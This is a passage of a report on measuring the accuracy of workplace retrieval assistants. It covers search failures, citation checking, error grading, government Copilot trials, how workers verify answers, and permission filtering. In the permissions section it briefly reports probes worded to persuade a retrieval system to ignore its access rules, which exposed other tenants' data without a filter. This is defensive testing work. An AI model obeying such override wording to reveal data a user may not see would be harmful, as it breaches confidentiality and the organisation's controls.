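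When two documents conflict, the model has to choose which one to rely on. *AuthorityBench* (Yao, Zhang and Bi, 2026) collects 120 yes-or-no questions on subjects such as medicine and current affairs, each with ten web pages of varying authority. Answers became more accurate when a model first scored the sources for authority and kept only the highest-scoring ones. This worked better than filtering by relevance. The models judged authority better from the site's name alone than when they also had some of the page's text. For the largest model, adding the text lowered the correlation with a ranking based on web links from 0.74 to 0.63.

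Internal files lack the links that help rank web pages, and an old policy looks just as official as its replacement. But the policy's owner knows which version is in force, which is a better guide than links. If the owner records this in a field that the search can read, the model doesn't have to infer it.

### The wrong passage, company or year

Sometimes the search fails because of how the software split the document into passages. In one of Leung and colleagues' examples, a user asks why the Philippines is prone to typhoons. The passage with the answer uses only "the country" instead of the name, so the search scored it too low to return. Their program classified 207 of the 832 errors as broken context of this kind. They then split the documents at sentence boundaries and passed more passages to the model, which cut such errors to 78 and raised overall accuracy from 73% to 83%.

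A search can also fail because of how the question is worded. *Where is My Troubleshooting Procedure?* (2026) tested a search for repair procedures in a large industrial system. The right procedure was among the top four passages 41% of the time when the question described the fault accurately, and 19% when it didn't. Workers who need a procedure often can't describe the fault accurately, so a test that uses only questions that do will make the search look better than it is.

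In large collections, search may also return passages on the right subject but from the wrong company. Amin's collection held 508,714 passages from the risk sections of 5,210 companies' annual reports. For a question about the supply-chain risks Moderna had disclosed, vector search returned eight passages on supply-chain risk from Entegris, Hayward Holdings, Open Text, Arrowhead Pharmaceuticals and NVIDIA, and none from Moderna. The same question had succeeded when the collection held a single month of filings.

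On five questions of this type, asked three times each, vector search passed 3 of 15 attempts. The other 12 replies named the right company and the right risks but cited no filing, so a worker could not have checked them. Amin suggests that filtering by each company's official identifier before ranking would very likely fix this, but did not test it. The embedding model was also small and could not read long passages in full, so a stronger one might do better.

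The same kind of filter helps with products and years. When a user asked Layer 6's system for the year of a governance report, the system mentioned both 2018 and 2021 because the passages discussed events in both years. The report was from 2018, and software could have stored that date with every passage.

### Answers spread over many documents

Many ordinary questions need more than one document. *WixQA* (Cohen, Burg and colleagues, 2025) includes 200 real questions from customers of the website builder Wix, with answers by its support experts, and 27% of those answers draw on more than one help article. When the search finds only some of the documents, the reply is often accurate but incomplete, so this failure lowers the completeness score more than the correctness score.

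One cause of wrong answers is that a single subject or source fills the search results. In a Layer 6 example, a user asked about the financing of two companies, and the top passages were all about the same one. Dhulipala and colleagues found a similar effect when drafting policies and reports, where a large collection can crowd out a small but necessary one. To prevent this, they rank passages within each collection and give each collection a share of the prompt. They tested this method on 100 drafting tasks, so its benefit for short questions is less certain.

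Better ranking can't help if no passage contains the connection a question depends on. Amin asked for the cybersecurity risks of every company where a named person was a director or officer. The person's surname appeared in none of the 5,210 risk sections, because companies disclose their officers in separate filings. Vector search passed none of its 15 attempts at such questions. A system that first looked up the person's companies in a network of linked records, and then fetched those companies' risk sections, passed 14. Over the whole test, that system used more than four times as much text as vector search.

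### Tables and databases

Ordinary text extraction can scramble a table or skip a chart, so the figure never reaches the model. *MM-BizRAG* tested 1,908 questions on 1,048 internal documents at JPMorgan Chase. A system that indexed only the text did well on questions about prose but clearly worse on tables and pictures. Patnaik and colleagues report that layout-aware extraction raised accuracy from 57.9% to 76.3% on charts and diagrams, and from 11.9% to 67.1% on pages where the text runs across columns or pages.

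To find this fault, the tester can supply the gold document twice, once as the assistant stored it and once as the original page. If the assistant answers correctly only from the original, the extraction lost information.

Answers drawn from databases go wrong differently, because the model writes a query and the answer is whatever the query returns. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (Ahmed, 2026) lists typical mistakes, such as using columns that do not exist, joining tables on the wrong key and confusing one kind of customer number with another. A query with a wrong join can run without an error and return a believable figure. For databases, the equivalent of supplying the right documents is supplying the right query or its result.

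In Amin's test, one system was asked for the most common place of incorporation among subsidiaries. It correctly replied Delaware, but gave a count of 2,415, which was the figure for a single company. The true count was 62,504. In another case, the system merged three people who shared the surname Lozano. Amin counted six false statements in 180 attempts. All six were mix-ups of this kind, and all came from the system that wrote database queries directly.

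That system became more dangerous when Amin gave it a fuller description of the database, because it started answering the hard questions wrongly instead of declining them. The safer design was to use an identification number to establish which person the user meant before reading anything else.

Ahmed compared two agents on 21 questions about invented company data. One turned each question straight into a query. The other first checked that it had identified the right customer and that the tables could be joined, and it could decline to answer. The first agent gave eight confident wrong answers and the second gave none. On the questions both answered, each was right 90% of the time, so the improvement came from declining to answer. The first agent had no way to decline, so the comparison exaggerates the gain for a company whose current product already can.

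### Unsupported statements and answers that should be refusals

Bloomberg's pilot exposed three problems with the assistant's citations: it invented links, cited real documents that did not contain the statement, and cited the right document without showing where in a long text the evidence was. *EvidenT* later tested two Llama models on about 500 of the pilot's questions. When simply told to cite sources, the smaller model invented a link in 31% of answers and the larger in 18%. When the models were told to cite a source after every sentence, the rates rose to 54% and 23%.

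Bloomberg's remedy has a model copy out relevant passages word for word. A program then compares each passage with the document it cites, using sequences of five words:

overlap = sequences in the passage that also occur in the document / all sequences in the passage

If the overlap is above 0.7, the program keeps the whole passage. If it is lower but above zero, the program keeps only the matching part. If it is zero, the program looks for the passage in the other search results and corrects the link, or drops the passage if it finds no match. A second model call then writes the reply from the remaining text. The share of answers that cited at least one gold document rose from 52% to 77% for the smaller model and from 73% to 93% for the larger, while response time increased by about two seconds per question.

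The check works because it depends on exact words, but this also limits it. Bloomberg does not intend it for answers that combine and rephrase many sources. Like any citation check, it also passes a sentence from an outdated policy.

Invented content may be less common than misreading. Leung and colleagues' program labelled 34 of the 832 errors as invented content and 178 as misinterpretation. In one misreading, the model was asked for two defendants' sentences and gave one person's sentence and the other's right to appeal. The program's detailed labels matched the human ones only 40.3% of the time, so these counts are rough.

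The program labelled only six errors as failures to decline, but this is an undercount because others are listed under different headings. For example, when asked where a company's shares were traded, the model answered "The New York Stock Exchange", although the documents did not contain this information. It had received irrelevant passages that mentioned New York, and Leung and colleagues use the case as an example of poor ranking.

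The tester can't diagnose this failure by supplying the right documents, because none exist, but can give the model the closest ones, such as the employee policy for a question about contractors, and see whether it declines to answer. These questions need to be counted separately from the 60 in the earlier example.

### How Adobe and Dell grade errors

Once a company knows where its errors come from, it has to decide which to fix first. At Adobe, Maharaj and colleagues grade an AI assistant's errors by whether users can notice them and what users can do about them. The assistant helps marketing staff by answering questions from product documentation and querying their company's data.

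| Level | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Severity 0 | The answer looks right but is wrong | "20 days", with a link to the old policy |
| Severity 1 | The answer looks wrong, and the user can't get a right one | An error message, however the worker rewords the question |
| Severity 2 | The answer looks wrong, but the user can get a right one | The canteen's opening hours, until the worker adds "abroad" |

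An answer that "looks right" to a new employee may look absurd to an expert, so Adobe's reviewers answer a series of narrower questions instead of choosing the level themselves. A decision tree turns their replies into a level, and experts settle disagreements. Experts who try to break the assistant also record the likely cause of each error, which may be a search failure, something the model made up or a gap in the documentation. Maharaj and colleagues present the framework as a way to calculate an error rate for each component, but they publish none of those rates.

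Grading errors by whether users can notice them gives developers more repairs to choose from. Maharaj and colleagues report that, in their earlier work, better explanations and interface changes brought gains comparable to a model upgrade. An assistant that displays the date of the policy it used may still give the wrong limit, but the worker has a chance to notice the error.

Dell's framework, by Chhabra and colleagues, scores each reply in a support conversation. In one call, GPT-4 receives the earlier conversation, the case description, the passages and the reply, and scores the reply from 0 to 1 on each of eight measures. The total is a weighted sum, S = Σ wᵢsᵢ. They tested two models on 237 short queries and 232 long ones. The table shows results for the long queries.

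| Measure | Weight | gpt-oss-120b | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements have support in the passages | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Search found the needed facts | 0.15 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Evidence was sufficient | 0.10 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Reply was helpful | 0.15 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Right type of reply, such as a diagnosis or a question | 0.10 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| Commands and identifiers were intact | 0.10 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
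| Reply addressed the right problem | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Steps fitted the case | 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Weighted total | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.71 |

Each measure points to a part of the system. Low scores for the facts found and the evidence suggest a search problem, while well-supported but unhelpful replies suggest a problem with how the model writes. More general measures did not clearly favor either model, because Llama scored higher for faithfulness and gpt-oss for relevance. The models' total scores differed by about 0.10 across the 63 long conversations, which is statistically significant. On short queries the gap was only 0.015, and its statistical significance depended on which model acted as judge.

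The judge's evidence scores call for caution. Both models used the same search pipeline, yet the judge scored the evidence behind gpt-oss's replies higher, at 0.74 versus 0.65. The judge grades everything in one call, so a good reply may have raised the evidence score. Having the judge grade the passages before it sees the reply would avoid this.

The weighted total can also hide a serious error. A reply that is perfect except for a corrupted command scores 0.90, because intact identifiers count for only 0.10 of the total. Chhabra and colleagues map totals to four severity bands, from critical to minor, but a company would be safer failing any reply that contains a wrong command, whatever its total.

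### Salesforce's 30-point gain from settings

Patnaik and colleagues at Salesforce report that changing three settings raised accuracy on WixQA from 62.5% to 92.5%. They increased the size of each passage from 512 to 2,048 tokens, increased the number of passages from 10 to 30, and replaced the general prompt with one written for the subject. On a benchmark of 200 questions, that gain would be 60 more correct answers.

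The main doubt is whether Salesforce chose the settings and measured the result on the same questions. The blog post doesn't mention held-out questions, and Cohen and colleagues do not divide their 200 expert-answered questions into tuning and test sets. Picking settings that happened to score well typically adds only a few points, so it would not explain a gain this large. The prompt is a bigger concern, because someone who has seen the long, step-by-step gold answers can write instructions that produce answers of that kind. The score will then overstate how well the assistant handles new questions.

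Much of the gain may simply reflect a poor starting point. The original settings retrieved at most 5,120 tokens, in ten passages of 512, while the source articles for a typical question in this set run to 5,928. The new settings allow up to 61,440, or 12 times as much text. An answer rarely needs a whole article, but an answer about a 15-step procedure will suffer if the passage stops at step seven. More text costs more to process, and Salesforce gives no figures for cost or speed. Wix's 6,221 help articles are a small, tidy collection compared with most companies' files.

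At Layer 6, similar changes raised accuracy by about ten points, which supports the direction of the finding but not its size. That gain was also measured on the questions that had revealed the faults. Patnaik and colleagues are less convincing when they conclude that accuracy depends on configuration and not on the model, because by their own breakdown, 40% of the errors left after tuning arose when the model wrote the answer. Their conclusion also credits the gain partly to new extraction and indexing features, although the body of the post attributes all 30 points to the three settings.

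It makes sense for a company to try the same changes, which take little effort, and measure them on its own holdout set. Patnaik and colleagues suggest a test of 20 to 50 questions. With 50 questions, a score of 90% has a 95% confidence interval of 79% to 96%, so the test can confirm a 30-point gain but not a five-point one. The automatic tuning that Salesforce planned to release in November 2026 adjusts the settings until they do well on a customer's questions, so the customer should keep some questions out of the tuning and use them for testing.

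### What deploying organisations say went wrong

Uber describes similar failures in Genie, its Slack assistant for on-call engineers, and says that making answers accurate and relevant "remains a significant challenge". According to *Enhanced Agentic-RAG for Internal On-Call Support Copilot*, ZenML's summary of Uber's account, experts wrote more than 100 test questions on over 40 security and privacy policies. Many answers were incomplete or inaccurate, or missed the relevant text, and Uber delayed the wider release until it had improved them.

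The cause reported most often is failure to give the model the right evidence. Uber and Adobe both name it, it explains JPMorgan Chase's trouble with tables and pictures, and whether the evidence was sufficient was among the lowest-scoring measures for both models Dell tested. The next most often reported, by Bloomberg and Adobe, is statements that the sources don't support. Only Adobe names gaps in the documentation as a cause, though this may be because the others were looking for faults in their software. None of these accounts publishes a count of errors by cause, and most introduce a technique their writers built, so the writers focus on the problems it solves.

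### Checking accuracy after release

An assistant can get worse when the documents it searches change, even if nobody changes the assistant itself. The answer to Amin's Moderna question went from right to wrong when the collection grew from one month of filings to twelve. A company should repeat its test after a large import or a new connector, as well as after any change of model, prompt or search settings. If a vendor runs the assistant, the company may not hear about every change, so it should also test on a regular schedule.

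Adobe replays the questions in its development and holdout sets before it launches a new feature. Software finds the questions where the reply or an internal decision has changed, and reviewers concentrate on those. This makes frequent testing practical, but it would miss an answer that stayed the same when the policy behind it changed. Document owners therefore still need to review the gold answers.

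Complaints are a poor substitute for testing because users report only the errors they notice, and by definition nobody who relies on the assistant notices a Severity 0 error at the time. An update can reduce complaints while doing more harm, as would have happened with Amin's database system when it began to give confident wrong answers instead of refusing.

Ratings have the same weakness. Bloomberg followed a version of its system with more than 200 users for five months, and its thumbs-up ratings were 28% better than the earlier design's. *EvidenT* treats this as a sign of user experience, not as proof of what caused the improvement. The ratings are also a weak measure of correctness, since a worker may give a thumbs-up to a wrong answer that looks right.

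People can find unnoticed errors by checking a random sample of real answers, including those that drew no complaint. In *Raising the bar with AI Assistant in Adobe Experience Platform* (2025), Krishnan and Maharaj write that Adobe at first tried to label nearly every question but switched to reviewing a sample when users began asking thousands a month.

The sample has to be large enough to show a change. Suppose 5% of answers normally contain a Severity 0 error and the rate doubles to 10%. In a monthly sample of 50, the expected number of errors rises from 2.5 to 5, but five or more would occur by chance about one month in ten even if the rate had not changed. In a sample of 200, the expected number rises from 10 to 20, and 20 or more would occur by chance in fewer than one month in a hundred. A company that can review only 50 answers a month should combine several months of results before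 it concludes that the assistant has got worse.

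## What trials with workers have found

A test with gold answers measures only the assistant. In a trial, workers ask their own questions and decide whether to believe the replies, so a trial can also show whether they notice mistakes. Published trials provide plenty of evidence on time saved and satisfaction but very little on accuracy, because most recorded workers' opinions of the answers without checking whether the answers were correct.

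### The UK Department for Business and Trade

The UK's Department for Business and Trade gave Microsoft 365 Copilot to 1,000 staff from October to December 2024 and published the results in *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). About 70% of the licences went to volunteers and the rest to a random sample of staff. For one week, usually in November, licence holders kept a diary of each use of Copilot, the time it took and the time they thought the task would have taken without it. The evaluators analysed 300 diaries, a response rate of 32%. Volunteers wrote 82% of them.

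The diary also included a question about whether people had "encountered any false or misleading information presented as fact" at any point in the pilot. Of the 300 respondents, 22% said yes, 43% said no, 11% were unsure, 22% did not answer and 3% had not used Copilot.

The 22% is the share of people who reported at least one false statement in three months, not the share of answers that were wrong. Someone who met one false statement counts the same as someone who met fifty. The figure also covers every use of Copilot, including many, such as correcting the tone of an email, that leave little room for factual error. Only 57 of the 1,424 uses in the diaries were searches for existing information. Most importantly, people can report only the errors they noticed, so the figure leaves out wrong answers that looked right.

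Users averaged 72 Copilot actions over the pilot. If every action had the same independent chance of containing an error, and users noticed every error, the 22% figure would imply about one error in 290 actions. At a rate of one in 20, about 97% of users would have met at least one error. Either errors were very rare, perhaps because most actions involved few facts, or users missed or forgot most of them, and the diaries don't show which.

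After removing outliers and entries they judged inaccurate, the evaluators had time estimates for 56 of the 57 searches, with an average saving of 1.1 hours. They then counted time spent on Copilot output that workers did not use as a loss, which lowered the average to 1.0 hours. Doing the same for tasks that workers took on only because Copilot was available lowered it to 0.7 hours, or 42 minutes. This second adjustment may be too harsh, since an extra search can be worthwhile. Neither adjustment accounts for wrong answers, so a worker who found a false figure in five minutes and put it in a briefing would still count as having saved a lot of time.

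To check the diaries, the evaluators watched 11 people do short tasks, some with Copilot and some without. A second analyst scored the outputs from 1 to 5 without knowing which came from Copilot users.

| Task | People with and without Copilot | Accuracy with Copilot | Accuracy without | Time with Copilot | Time without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising two reports | 3 and 2 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 12 min 37 s | 41 min 34 s |
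| Writing an email | 3 and 2 | 4.3 | 4.0 | 7 min 30 s | 7 min 43 s |
| Analysing data in Excel | 3 and 3 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 25 min 1 s | 20 min 33 s |
| Making a PowerPoint slide | 3 and 3 | 1.5 | 5.0 | 10 min 47 s | 18 min 30 s |

Groups this small can't prove much, however large the gap. There are only 20 ways to divide six people into two groups of three, so even if every non-user had outscored every Copilot user, a complete split like that, in either direction, would occur by chance one time in ten. For the groups of three and two, it would occur one time in five. The department asks readers to treat these results with caution. None of the tasks required finding an answer in the department's own files, so even a large version of this experiment would provide little evidence about Copilot as a search tool.

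### Other government trials

Three other government evaluations covered more people. The Government Digital Service reported on 12 UK public bodies in its *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), the Department for Work and Pensions published *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026), and Australia's Digital Transformation Agency ran a trial across the federal government.

| Evaluation | Dates | Licences | Survey responses | Users' estimates of time saved |
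|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government Digital Service | September to December 2024 | 20,000 | 7,115 | 26 minutes a day |
| Department for Work and Pensions | October 2024 to March 2025 | 3,549 | 1,716 users and 2,535 non-users | 19 minutes a day on average across eight tasks, and 26 on searching |
| Digital Transformation Agency | January to June 2024 | 5,765 | 831 at the end | About an hour a day on summaries, first drafts and searches |

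The evidence from the Department for Business and Trade and the Department for Work and Pensions is not separate from that of the large UK trial, because both departments were among its 12 bodies. The 26-minute average in that trial comes from a survey in which users chose a range, such as "more than an hour". The evaluators took the middle of each range and counted the top one as 60 minutes. Over 70% of users agreed that Copilot reduced the time they spent searching for information and on routine tasks. The only published findings on accuracy are comments from users who worried about incorrect information.

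The Department for Work and Pensions trial has the strongest design of the four because it also surveyed staff without Copilot and compared the two groups after adjusting for job, grade and enthusiasm for AI. However, staff got their licences by volunteering or being nominated by colleagues, nobody measured their work beforehand, and every outcome is self-reported. The adjustment can't remove differences that the survey didn't cover. 85% of users rated the accuracy of Copilot's meeting notes as good or very good. People who attended a meeting can check its notes from memory, but people who search for a policy usually don't know what it says. In interviews, some users complained that searches returned documents that shared one word with the request but were otherwise unrelated.

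Most participants in the Australian focus groups had encountered inaccurate or invented statements, which the Digital Transformation Agency describes as typically believable but ill-informed. That is far more than the 22% in the British diaries. Part of the gap may come from the method, since people in a group discussion remember incidents that they would leave out of a form. Participants also found that search often returned outdated or irrelevant documents, and that Copilot could not give priority to documents from their own team. It showed at most three sources and did not explain why it had chosen them.

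In the Australian evaluation, verifying and editing the output cancelled some of the time saved, and for some activities up to 7% of participants said that Copilot added time. Some said that checking and editing a summary took longer than writing it themselves, according to iTnews' *Gov Copilot trial unsettled by usage metrics and unmet expectations*. Newman, McDonald and colleagues (2025) evaluated a separate trial with 218 staff at the Australian Treasury. By the end, only about a quarter of participants used Copilot frequently. Many participants blamed limits in its abilities and accuracy, as IDM's *Treasury Copilot Trial Reveals Mixed Results* reports.

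All of these trials tested Copilot as it worked in 2024 and early 2025, and both the models and the search behind it have changed since. The findings about workers' habits may remain accurate for longer than the findings about errors.

### Company trials and newer evidence

Bloomberg's *EvidenT* comes closest to measuring accuracy with real users, because its citation test uses questions that staff asked during a pilot of the assistant. But an answer can cite the right document and still misstate it. In the five-month deployment that followed, 90% of users kept using the assistant, and their relevance ratings for its answers rose by 19%. Like thumbs-up ratings, these figures are better evidence that people find a tool useful than that its answers are right.

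Another company gave five departments a chatbot that searched about 2,300 pages of its internal wiki. *A survey* (2026) reports that staff found answers to simple questions, such as the company's total sales in 2023, about 80% faster than by hand. For questions that needed several pages and some arithmetic, the time saving was 95.5%. These figures mean little without the share of answers that were right. The saving on arithmetic questions is the most doubtful, because a worker checking a total has to find the figures and add them up again, which is most of the original job.

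*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on tools that organisations offer to customers, patients, students or employees, and finds that direct studies in real settings are rare. Most of the evidence comes from experiments with quizzes, product searches or medical scenarios. In one experiment, members of the public who used a leading model to work out what was wrong with a patient identified the condition less often than the model did alone, and no more often than people using their ordinary resources. This result is a reason not to rely on benchmark scores.

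A company can close this gap in its own pilot. It could pick 200 of the pilot's answers at random, have experts mark them, and ask the user who received each answer, before showing them the mark, whether anything in it had seemed wrong. The experts' marks would give the error rate, and comparing them with the users' replies would show what share of the errors users noticed. The government trials asked users a similar question but did not identify which answers were wrong.

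### Whether people open the sources

Citations help only if people use them. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) had 12 undergraduates put questions to nine public chatbots and judge whether the answers were accurate. Software recorded when the students hovered over or clicked on a reference. ChatGPT had the highest rates, about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Satisfaction nevertheless averaged more than 4 out of 5 for most of the chatbots. Twelve students are too few for precise rates, and they had no stake in the answers. A worker who has to sign a report has more reason to check, but also has less time and, unlike the students, may not have been asked to assess accuracy.

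Users in the Department for Business and Trade generally said they checked the AI's output, but some did not if they had no plans to share the result. Many participants in the Australian government's trial searched Copilot's output for invented statements, according to IDM's *APS Copilot Trial Highlights Information Governance Shortcomings*. These are self-reports, which may overstate checking because few people would tell an evaluator that they never do it.

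Sources can make people less careful. *When Should I Trust This* (2026) describes an experiment in which people had more confidence in answers that came with sources. Those who checked the sources were better at deciding when to rely on an answer, though they still accepted some wrong ones. Some participants in *The Decision to Verify* (2026) checked a chatbot's answer by asking the same chatbot again. Similarly, asking a workplace assistant "Are you sure?" will not help if its index holds only the old version of a policy.

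Warnings do little to change this. In one experiment that Blanchard and colleagues review, the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how much medical students followed its diagnostic advice. Cited sources and visible inconsistencies worked better because they make errors easier to find. Explanations led people to rely more on answers, whether right or wrong. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail also looked promising, and helped people detect errors in three kinds of task. An organisation that has traced its assistant's errors could therefore tell staff, for example, that the assistant often quotes superseded policies, which is more useful than a general notice at the foot of every answer.

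### How many errors a check catches

In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) directly measured how people check AI answers. The researchers, at Australia's national science agency, gave 162 members of the public in the United States 15 AI-written answers each about three articles on threatened animals. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the whole article, another saw the three passages that keyword search ranked highest, and the third saw an explanation written by a language model.

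The published results give the share of judgements that were right and the share of answers that people accepted. From these it is possible to work out c, the share of wrong answers that people caught. If h is the share of right answers that they accepted,

judgements right = 0.7h + 0.3c

answers accepted = 0.7h + 0.3(1 − c)

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves 0.3(2c − 1). For the group with the whole article, the difference is 0.857 − 0.715 = 0.142, so c is about 74%. The table's last column comes from this calculation, which assumes that exactly 30% of the answers in each group were wrong.

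| What people could consult | Seconds per judgement | Judgements right | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 71.5% | 74% |
| Three passages | 33.0 | 83.1% | 64.7% | 81% |
| An AI explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 86.5% | 40% |

The small differences in overall accuracy between the groups were not statistically significant. People with the AI explanation accepted nearly every answer, so they missed more than half of the wrong ones, but they were just as confident as the others. People with passages caught the most errors but also rejected more right answers. On answers that summarised or listed several points, people with the whole article made better judgements than those with the AI explanation. They also did better than those with passages, but that difference could be due to chance.

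The explanations in this experiment were unusually risky because Irons and colleagues told the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, and told participants that a different AI would check it. A model told to look for contradictions might do better. Participants also had the right article in front of them and had to consult it, since the researchers excluded those who didn't. Office workers can skip the check, and the link in an answer may lead to the wrong document. The 74% and 81% are therefore probably closer to the best that ordinary checking can achieve than to what office workers achieve.

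### When checking pays

Suppose that finding an answer by hand takes 12 minutes, getting one from the assistant takes 1 minute, and checking it takes 3. If the answer passes the check, the worker has spent 4 minutes. If it fails, the worker searches by hand after all and has spent 16. When the assistant is right with probability p, the average time is

4 + 12 × (1 − p) minutes,

which is less than 12 when p is more than 4/12. The tool saves time if more than a third of its answers are right. If a check takes 9 minutes, the average becomes 10 + 12 × (1 − p), and more than 83% must be right. In general, the assistant saves time when

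p > (time to ask + time to check) / time to search by hand.

The best baseline on EnterpriseRAG-Bench, which answered 69% of questions correctly, would pass comfortably with the short check and fail with the long one. Making answers easier to check can therefore help as much as making them more accurate. If a citation links to the top of a 60-page handbook, checking the answer may take 9 minutes. In Bloomberg's system, clicking a citation opens the exact passage, with the text highlighted.

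By the same formula, even a perfect assistant saves no time if a worker can find the document by hand in 4 minutes, because asking and checking take just as long. If the hand search takes an hour, 7% accuracy is enough to break even. When the assistant replies that no rule exists, there is no passage to open, so checking the reply properly takes the full 12-minute search. A worker who always does this saves no time on those questions.

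The 12 minutes should be the hand-search time for the questions the assistant gets right, because workers who find an answer wrong still have to search by hand. Suppose the assistant gets 70% of questions right, but these are mostly easy ones that take 5 minutes by hand. The saving is 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 minutes per question, less than the 4 minutes spent on asking and checking. The tool wastes time even if difficult questions raise the average hand search to 12 minutes. A pilot that records only the average search time would not show this loss.

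All of this assumes that the check catches every error and never rejects a right answer. It also assumes that the hand search always succeeds, which makes the old way of working look better than it is. The next table replaces the perfect check with the results from Irons and colleagues. It covers 100 questions, of which the assistant answers 70 correctly, and each check still takes 3 minutes. Searching by hand for all 100 answers would take 1,200 minutes.

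| How workers check | Hand searches still needed | Total minutes | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A perfect check | 30 | 760 | 0 |
| The whole article | 29 | 742 | 8 |
| Three passages | 35 | 824 | 6 |
| An AI explanation | 14 | 562 | 18 |
| No check | 0 | 100 | 30 |

Workers who check answers less carefully save more time, because when they miss an error they also skip the manual search that would have corrected it. A trial that measures only time will therefore favour careless workers and assistants whose mistakes are hardest to see. Self-reported savings, such as the 42 minutes per search in the Department for Business and Trade, have this weakness.

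To compare two ways of checking, a company has to estimate how long it takes to put right each wrong answer that gets through. Reading the AI explanation instead of the whole article saves 180 minutes per 100 questions but lets through 10 more wrong answers, so it is worthwhile only if each one takes less than about 18 minutes to put right. Dropping the check altogether saves 642 minutes and lets through 22 more, or about 29 minutes saved for each. Not checking is reasonable for the canteen's opening hours, but a check of a few minutes is worthwhile for the limit on working abroad, where a mistake can leave an employee in breach of the policy.

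## Enforcing permissions during retrieval

An answer can be correct, complete and easy to check, and still contain something the worker had no right to see. Search scores don't depend on who is asking, and a confidential file is often the best match because it covers the subject in the most detail. When an engineer at the example company asks about working from abroad, the personnel department's draft, with its new 15-day limit, will probably rank near the top.

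Arceo and Narsing, who work at the software company Red Hat, require every passage to pass a permission test as well as a relevance test. Their design assumes that the language model may repeat anything it receives, so the permission check has to come before the text enters the prompt. An instruction such as "do not mention drafts" comes too late, because the model already has the draft.

### What happens without a filter

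Arceo and Narsing tested the rule on three invented tenants (customers or business units that share one system). The finance, engineering and legal tenants had 100 documents each, with some overlap in subject. In 300 probes for each set-up, a user from one tenant asked for another tenant's material. Search returned at least one forbidden passage in 98% to 100% of probes without a permission filter, and no forbidden passages with it.

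The first figure is unsurprising, since the probes asked for forbidden documents and a working search finds what people ask for. It does not estimate how often ordinary questions would expose such documents. The zero is more informative, although 300 clean probes on their own are compatible with a leak rate of up to about 1%. The stronger reason to trust the filter is that a program compares the user's attributes, such as team and role, with those attached to each passage, so the wording of the question does not affect the result. In 90 further probes, the question was worded to persuade the system to ignore its rules. Unfiltered search returned another tenant's data in 62% or 80% of them, depending on the set-up, while filtered search did so in none.

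The filter has to run on a server that users cannot alter. In one version of the test, an application on the user's side ran the steps and called the filtered search. It leaked nothing, but someone who tampered with the application could make it call an unfiltered search instead.

The three tenants had no documents in common, so their permissions were much simpler than those of a real company, where groups contain other groups and people share single files with a named colleague. Arceo and Narsing found that their access rules gave the right decision in all 48 cases of a separate check, but they acknowledge that deeply nested permissions could make the rules hard to manage.

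### Filtering before and after ranking

Search software can filter out forbidden passages before or after ranking. If it filters before, it picks the top results only from passages the user may open. If it filters after, it picks the top results from all passages and then removes the forbidden ones.

Suppose the search returns ten passages for the engineer's question. Seven come from a closed personnel folder that holds the draft, comments on it and minutes of meetings about it. The other three are the old policy, the travel-expenses guide and an intranet post about visiting foreign offices. The current policy, titled "Temporary cross-border remote working", ranks eleventh.

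| | Filtering after ranking | Filtering before ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Top ten results | Seven forbidden, three permitted | Ten permitted |
| Passages that reach the model | 3 | 10 |
| Current policy | Missing | Included, in fourth place |
| Likely answer | "20 days", from the old policy | "30 days", from the current policy |

Neither method shows the engineer a forbidden passage, but the late filter produces a wrong answer whose cause is easy to misdiagnose. A personnel officer who asks the same question gets all ten passages, so a tester with wide permissions may never reproduce the engineer's error.

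The usual remedy is to fetch more results than the model needs. If the user is allowed to open a fraction p of the best matches, the search has to fetch about k/p passages to get k permitted ones. To get ten, it has to fetch about 33 if the user can open 30% of the matches, and 1,000 if the user can open 1%. Late filtering therefore works worst for contractors and new staff, who can open the fewest documents.

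Arceo and Narsing measured this loss with a late filter that fetched five times as many passages as it needed. Recall in the top five fell from 1.000 in a collection of 100 passages to 0.100 with 1,000, 0.010 with 10,000 and 0.002 with 50,000. Each value is exactly 100 divided by the size of the collection, apparently because of how they built the test, so the figures don't predict recall at a real company. The downward trend is still right, because forbidden passages take up more of a fixed number of places as their number grows.

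*Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) found no such loss. It tests the items that an assistant remembers from one conversation to the next, each with its own audience. Without a filter, forbidden items entered 82,266 of 100,000 contexts (the text the model receives before it answers), at an average of 2.7 items each. Early and late filtering both kept out every forbidden item and found the permitted items equally often. But each test history contained only eight distracting items, and the late filter looked at 20 results, so there was always room for the permitted items. That isn't guaranteed in a search over half a million company files.

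The advantage of late filtering is that it leaves few enough candidates to check each one with the source system, whereas an early filter normally relies on access lists stored with the passages, which can be out of date. *RAG Authorization*, a guide from the permission system OpenFGA, shows how to add document-level checks to a RAG pipeline with any framework or vector database. A company can also filter at both points. Arceo and Narsing's system has the database search only permitted passages, then checks the results again. Some databases can't apply permissions during the search, so a buyer should ask the vendor whether the product's database can.

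The permission check adds little delay. In Arceo and Narsing's tests it added about 19 milliseconds, mostly from contacting the sign-in server, while the model took three to seven seconds to answer. Running every step on the server, which keeps users from bypassing the filter, added about three seconds per question. Filtering can also improve answers. In the memory study, recall in the top five was 0.298 higher with early filtering than without any filter, because forbidden items no longer took places from permitted ones.

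### Where the 86.1% figure comes from

In *Protection Is Not One Event*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 118 studies of ways to protect RAG systems, 26 of which mainly measured whether a system kept forbidden documents out. They conclude that late permission checks are far riskier than early ones. Their main evidence is a 2026 study by Rohith Namboothiri in which, they write, filtering after the search still exposed forbidden content in 86.1% of queries.

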